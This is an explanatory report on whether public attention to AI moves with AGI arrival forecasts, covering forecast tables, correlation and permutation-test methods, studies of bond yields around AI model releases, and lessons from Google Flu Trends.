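Readings in the table form a series only if they have the same forecasters and milestone. A date marked "by" is when someone saved the page, so the reading may be slightly older.

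| Reading | Forecasters | Milestone | Median or stated forecast | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | AI researchers | All tasks | 2059 | |
| 31 Oct 2022 | Metaculus | Weak question | 2028 | |
| 31 Oct 2022 | Metaculus | Strong question | 2040 | |
| Late Mar 2023 | Metaculus | Weak question | About 2025 | |
| Late Mar 2023 | Metaculus | Strong question | About 2033 | |
| 2023 | AI researchers | All tasks | 2047 | |
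| Dec 2024 | Metaculus | Strong question | 2031 | |
| By 21 Dec 2024 | Metaculus | Weak question | Dec 2026 | Sep 2025–Oct 2029 |
| Jan 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | |
| Feb 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | |
| By 22 Feb 2025 | Metaculus | Strong question | Apr 2030 | Oct 2026–Apr 2038 |
| By 9 Aug 2025 | Metaculus | Strong question | Jul 2032 | Nov 2027–Dec 2041 |
| Late Oct 2025 | Metaculus | Weak question | Oct 2027 | |
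| Late Oct 2025 | Metaculus | Strong question | Jun 2033 | Oct 2028–Jun 2045 |
| Feb 2026 | AI safety leaders | AGI | 2033 | |
| By 15 Mar 2026 | Metaculus | Strong question | Sep 2032 | |
| Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 | |
| Apr–May 2026 | Expert panel | Panel agrees AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2039–2065 |
| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | |
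| 10 Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | |
| 10 Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project authors | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | |
| Reported 19 Nov 2026 | Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 | |

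## Testing whether attention moves with forecasts

Since ChatGPT's release, talk about AI has grown and many forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved earlier. The two are probably strongly correlated, but that correlation is nearly worthless as evidence that attention tracks belief, because almost any two quantities that trend over the same years are correlated.

### Levels and changes

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether two series tend to be above or below their own averages at the same time. A series that keeps rising is below its average early on and above it later, and one that keeps falling does the reverse. So any two such series correlate strongly, even if they have nothing to do with each other.

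The following numbers are invented. They show an attention index and the median forecast of AGI's arrival in six successive years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10 | 40 | 45 | 44 | 60 | 58 |
| Median arrival year | 2050 | 2040 | 2039 | 2034 | 2033 | 2028 |
| Change in attention | | +30 | +5 | −1 | +16 | −2 |
| Change in median, in years | | −10 | −1 | −5 | −1 | −5 |

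The levels of the attention index and the median forecast date, in the first two rows of figures, correlate at −0.94. The correlation is negative because higher attention goes with earlier dates, as we would expect if attention tracked belief. But the median correlates slightly more strongly with the year numbers 1 to 6, at −0.96, than with the attention index.

Comparing changes removes most of this problem. The changes in the last two rows correlate at only −0.47, and even that depends on the first change, when some shock, perhaps a release like ChatGPT, moved both series a long way. The other four changes correlate at +0.84, the opposite sign from the one expected. In those years the forecast moved most when attention dipped and hardly moved when attention rose.

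The +0.84 correlation isn't good evidence either. Of the four remaining changes in the median, two are small and two are large, and there are only six ways to arrange them over four years. Two of the six give a correlation this strong, positive or negative, so chance alone would produce one a third of the time. At most, this example shows that both series reacted to one shock.

Comparing changes adds noise, which can hide a real link. If each attention reading has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 4.2 (3 × √2). The comparison also misses slow effects. If people need two years of headlines before they revise their expectations, this year's change in attention should match a change in forecasts two years later. A researcher can test for such a delay but should choose its length beforehand, because someone who tries ten delays will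 usually find one that fits. Median dates also drift later when nothing happens, as the Metaculus calculation showed, so it makes sense to subtract that drift first.

### How an event test works

An event test asks whether something moves when a known event occurs, so it doesn't depend on long trends. For model releases, the steps are:

1. List the releases using a fixed rule, such as every major model from certain laboratories, before looking at the outcome.
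2. For each release, subtract the outcome's value 15 trading days before from its value 15 trading days after.
3. Average these changes over all releases.
4. Replace the release dates with random dates and calculate the average again. Repeat this a few thousand times.
5. Count how often the random dates give a result as extreme as the real one.

The last two steps are a permutation test. If 60 of 5,000 random sets produce a fall at least as large as the real one, the two-sided p-value is about 2 × 61/5,001, or 0.024. The extra 1 in 61 and 5,001 counts the real result as one of the draws. If releases had no effect and their timing was random, a result this extreme would occur about 2.4% of the time.

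One release is rarely enough to detect an effect. Suppose the outcome is a bond yield that typically moves 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day. Over 30 trading days, random moves add up to about 33 basis points (6 × √30), which would hide an effect of 20 basis points. Averaging over 24 releases reduces the noise to about 7 basis points, if their windows don't overlap.

The same test would work for AGI talk. A researcher could measure searches for "AGI" and the median Metaculus date around each release, then check whether the releases that raised searches most also moved the date most. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Economists have run the test on bond yields, which might reflect what investors believe about AGI.

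### Why expected AGI might move interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either expectation would push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple version of the standard theory,

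r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If investors came to expect 5% growth, the rate would rise to 6%. It would also rise to 6% if they still expected 2% growth but now saw a 3% yearly risk of extinction.

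A high real rate could therefore indicate that investors expect AI to change the world, but not whether they are hopeful or afraid. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would eliminate them.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, though the periods overlap, so the data are less informative than the number of points suggests. In the forum post that introduced the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors thought transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin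 on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations still weren't showing up in interest rates.

### Bond yields around 47 model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) introduced the event test for AI releases and found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Almost all the models in the original sample were closed, which means their developers keep the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) private.

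*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the test with many more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The sample has 47 releases, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5 in August 2025. The 24 closed models come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The 23 open ones are mostly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, with a few from Google and OpenAI.

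Because the windows around releases often overlap, Björkegren used a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day before and after a release and adds the effects on days that fall within more than one window. The table shows the total change in yields from 15 business days before a release to 15 after, relative to the trend, with p-values in brackets.

| Bond maturity | Open releases, basis points | Closed releases, basis points | Difference |
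|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −4.5 (0.50) | −9.8 (0.07) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| 5 years | +11.6 (0.13) | −19.8 (under 0.01) | 31.4 (under 0.01) |
| 10 years | +12.8 (0.07) | −19.5 (under 0.01) | 32.3 (under 0.01) |
| 30 years | +12.8 (0.06) | −17.6 (0.01) | 30.4 (under 0.01) |

Yields on longer-term bonds fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. When all releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero. Yields on inflation-linked bonds moved in the same directions, but by less. Inflation expectations also rose around open releases and fell around closed ones.

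Björkegren ran two kinds of permutation test, each with 5,000 draws. The first replaced the release dates with random business days. The second kept the real dates but randomly divided them into an "open" group and a "closed" group, to check whether an arbitrary split would produce a gap this large. Both broadly supported the main results. The rise around open releases is the weakest finding. When Björkegren used simple median changes instead of the regression, most of the rise stayed within the range that covers 90% of random draws. In these tests, the regression's 95% intervals had only about 91–92% coverage, so the p-values in the table are slightly too small.

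To track AGI forecasts, Björkegren measured how the median on Metaculus's strong question shifted over the same 30 days. Björkegren plots these shifts without listing their values, but reports that they were similar for open and closed releases. If yields followed only beliefs about when AGI will arrive, they should have moved the same way around both kinds of release.

Björkegren also compared releases after which the AGI date moved earlier with those after which it moved later, and found no meaningful difference in yields. Andrews and Farboodi did find a difference in a July 2026 revision, which covers 30 release dates through December 2025. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the Metaculus date moved earlier, while the changes around the other 13 were statistically insignificant. The results may differ because Andrews and Farboodi's main sample has only closed models, while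 Björkegren's combines closed and open models, whose effects may cancel out. For closed models alone, Björkegren found that yields did fall more if the AGI date moved earlier, but the estimate was very imprecise.

Andrews and Farboodi also correlated the size of the changes, as recommended above. In windows of 15 trading days either side of a release, the rank correlation between the change in the 20-year bond yield and the change in the Metaculus date was 0.59, so yields tended to fall most when the date moved earlier by the most. With 30 days either side, the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

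Permutation tests assume that release dates are random, but laboratories may rush a release to answer a rival. Andrews and Farboodi therefore added a test that keeps the dates fixed and shifts the yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction. For the 17 releases that brought the AGI date forward, the short-window result remained significant in this test after a correction for testing many bonds (p = 0.03), but the long-window result did not (p = 0.12).

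The studies give fairly good evidence that something about closed AI releases matters to bond investors, but it is much less certain that what matters is the date of AGI.

### What else could move yields

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall in yields means lower expected growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Taken literally, each release cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and all 30 together cut it by 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this is hard to believe, and economists have suggested several other mechanisms.

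One is that AGI could enrich only some people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. In such a model, the people whose saving determines bond prices may not share in the gains. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), models households that expect their wealth to determine how much AI labor they will control, and finds substantially higher rates before the technology arrives. Expected AGI can therefore push rates either way under reasonable-looking assumptions.

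Yields may also fall because faster growth makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth could lower yields by about 70 basis points. This would explain falling yields without any loss of optimism about AI. However, safer debt should also have changed the price of insurance against a US government default, and Andrews and Farboodi found little change in that price around releases.

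Many forces unrelated to beliefs about AGI also move yields. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*, from October 2026, attributes the rise to heavy borrowing by technology companies, and Wolfers (2026), in *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market*, discusses the AI build-out alongside the government's own borrowing. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports a JPMorgan strategist's view that rising yields may partly reflect an expected productivity boom. Seven weeks later, the 10-year yield fell 9 basis points in one day, to 5.10%. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the drop to fears about AI and growth, even though two inflation reports that day were higher than expected. Commentators can evidently use AI to explain a move in either direction, so a single day's yield does not measure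 beliefs about AGI.

### Four periods compared

The attention counts and forecasts collected so far are too sparse to correlate their changes properly, but they allow a rough comparison. Unless stated otherwise, forecasts in the table are Metaculus medians for the strong question, and call counts are FactSet's latest figures for the S&P 500.

| Period | Attention | Forecasts | Did they move together? |
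|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to mid-2023 | Calls mentioning AI: 78 to 182. AI articles a month on 18 news sites: 132 to 842 | 2040 to about 2033 by late March | Yes, after one shock |
| 2024 | Calls mentioning AI: 214, 212 and 212 in the first three quarters | About 2033 in March 2023; 2031 in December 2024 | Unknown |
| 2025 | Executives avoid "AGI". Calls mentioning AI: 218 to 314 by the third quarter | April 2030 in February; June 2033 in October | Not for AI; unknown for AGI |
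| September to November 2026 | No usable count | Two forecasting groups move much earlier | Unknown |

Between ChatGPT's release and mid-2023, attention rose and forecast dates for AGI moved earlier, within a few months of each other. This is the best case of the two moving together, but like the first change in the invented example, it was one shock that would have moved almost any measure of interest in AI. AGI's share of AI articles also stayed at about 1.9%, so the attention was mostly to AI in general. Forecasts had already started to move before the surge in coverage. Andrews and Farboodi describe a separate Metaculus question on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, where the probability climbed steeply between January and June 2022 and again after ChatGPT. No published series of searches for "AGI" covers these months, and no readings for the strong question are available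 between late March and the summer.

Company talk about AI levelled off for three quarters in 2024. Between March 2023 and December 2024, the strong median moved to a date about two years earlier, but without a reading from early 2024, we can't tell whether it moved before or during the plateau. The weak median moved later over the same period, from about 2025 to December 2026, partly because time passed without AGI. A researcher with Metaculus's full history could easily settle the timing, but would still be comparing talk about AI with forecasts of AGI, since nobody has counted mentions of "AGI" on earnings calls.

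**The retreat from "AGI" in 2025.** Whether attention moved with forecasts depends on the word measured. Mentions of "AI" on earnings calls jumped even as the strong median moved 38 months later. The retreat from "AGI" does match the later dates, but the timing makes it hard to attribute both to disappointment with GPT-5, because the median had already moved 27 of those months by 9 August, two days after the model came out. It's also uncertain whether total use of "AGI" fell, because no published news count covers 2025 and companies were adopting the AGI Disclosure Index's terms faster in the second half of the year.

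Between September and November 2026, forecasts from two small groups, the AI Futures Project and Sentinel, moved sharply earlier. Attention probably rose too, with GPT-6 Astra's release and OpenAI's claims about AGI, but this is hard to confirm because FactSet hasn't published figures for the second or third quarter and Trump's renaming of AI distorted counts of "super intelligence". Searches for "AGI" are the best place to start, since the renaming should not have affected them. Even a jump in searches wouldn't show that the public was responding to the same evidence as the AI Futures Project, which revised its forecast because of an estimate of how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Most people searching for "AGI" had surely never seen that estimate. The latest Metaculus reading, from March, is too old to help.

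Attention to AI and forecasts of AGI clearly moved together in only one of the four periods, and they moved apart in another. There isn't enough data to judge the other two.

### Why they come apart

Counting mentions of AGI doesn't distinguish an essay that predicts AGI by 2030 from one that considers it very unlikely by 2043. For example, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) notes in its introduction that ChatGPT and other advances had drawn the world's attention to AGI. It then multiplies ten probabilities, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding war, and estimates a 0.4% chance of AGI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The judges of the contest it entered had given estimates between about 10% and 45%.

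People can also lose interest in a topic without changing their beliefs about it. Someone who searches for "what is AGI" in 2023 and decides that it will come by 2030 has no need to repeat the search in 2024. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both late 2022 and January 2025, while news coverage of AI multiplied. If people mostly search when they learn something new, the level of searching should match the change in forecasts, rather than level matching level or change matching change. In the invented example, this comparison gives a correlation of +0.54, again with the wrong sign. The hypothesis is reasonable, but trying all three comparisons and reporting the best one would provide very little evidence for it.

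Saturation affects forecasts as well as counts of earnings calls. The probability on the Metaculus question about human-level AI before 2040 has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023, so even very good news about AI could hardly raise it. Forecast dates have a similar problem, because a forecast can't move seven years earlier when only two years remain. One solution is to measure the change as a share of the time left. The strong median's move from 2040 to 2033 in early 2023 removed about 40% of the remaining time. A one-year move in November 2026, from the end of 2028 to the end of 2027, removes almost half.

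The changes in vocabulary and commercial motives described earlier can also keep attention from moving with forecasts. They are a particular problem because they tend to affect many speakers at once, so averaging over more companies doesn't remove their effect.

### The case for measuring attention anyway

Google Trends provides free weekly figures for dozens of countries, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has collected AGI dates only once. Attention measures also cover people whom forecasting projects rarely ask, such as students in Brazil, the managers of a regional bank or the readers of a local paper. If any of them suddenly became interested in AGI, it would probably show up first in searches or articles.

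Research on investors shows that attention data can be useful without indicating a direction, as long as the researcher knows what outcome to test them against. Da and colleagues found that search interest in a stock captured investors' attention sooner than earlier measures did. It mainly reflected the attention of individual investors, who are otherwise hard to observe, rather than professionals. Their searches predicted short-term prices even though they didn't show whether each person wanted to buy or sell.

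What companies say can also be informative if the terms are specific. Borri and colleagues measured how closely companies' share prices moved with the use of AI agents, and found that this exposure predicted both later mentions of agents and hiring. For each standard deviation increase in exposure, growth in job advertisements was 2.1% slower over the next six months. Exposure to AI use in general did not reliably predict mentions of agents or AI deployment once exposure to agents was taken into account. This supports counting narrow terms instead of "AI", but companies can already report on using agents, which isn't true of AGI as most people understand it.

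The best-known failure is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu cases from searches a week or two before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It performed well at first but missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

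Part of the problem was that Google had searched 50 million queries for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With that many candidates, some will match by accident. Queries about high school basketball, for example, follow the flu season because both peak in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related health queries, which altered what people searched for when they felt ill.

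Still, Lazer and colleagues found that combining the searches with CDC figures from a few weeks earlier gave better estimates than either source alone. The official figures corrected the level of the estimates, and the searches added more recent information.

The CDC publishes weekly figures on flu, but nobody does the same for when the public expects AGI, so an attention index could drift away from public beliefs for years before anyone noticed. The closest substitute would be a regular survey that asks a random sample the same question each time. With 1,000 respondents, it would estimate the share of people who expect AGI by 2035 to within about three percentage points. Four surveys a year would be enough to check whether changes in searches predict changes in belief. If they do, search data could be used to estimate beliefs in the weeks between surveys.
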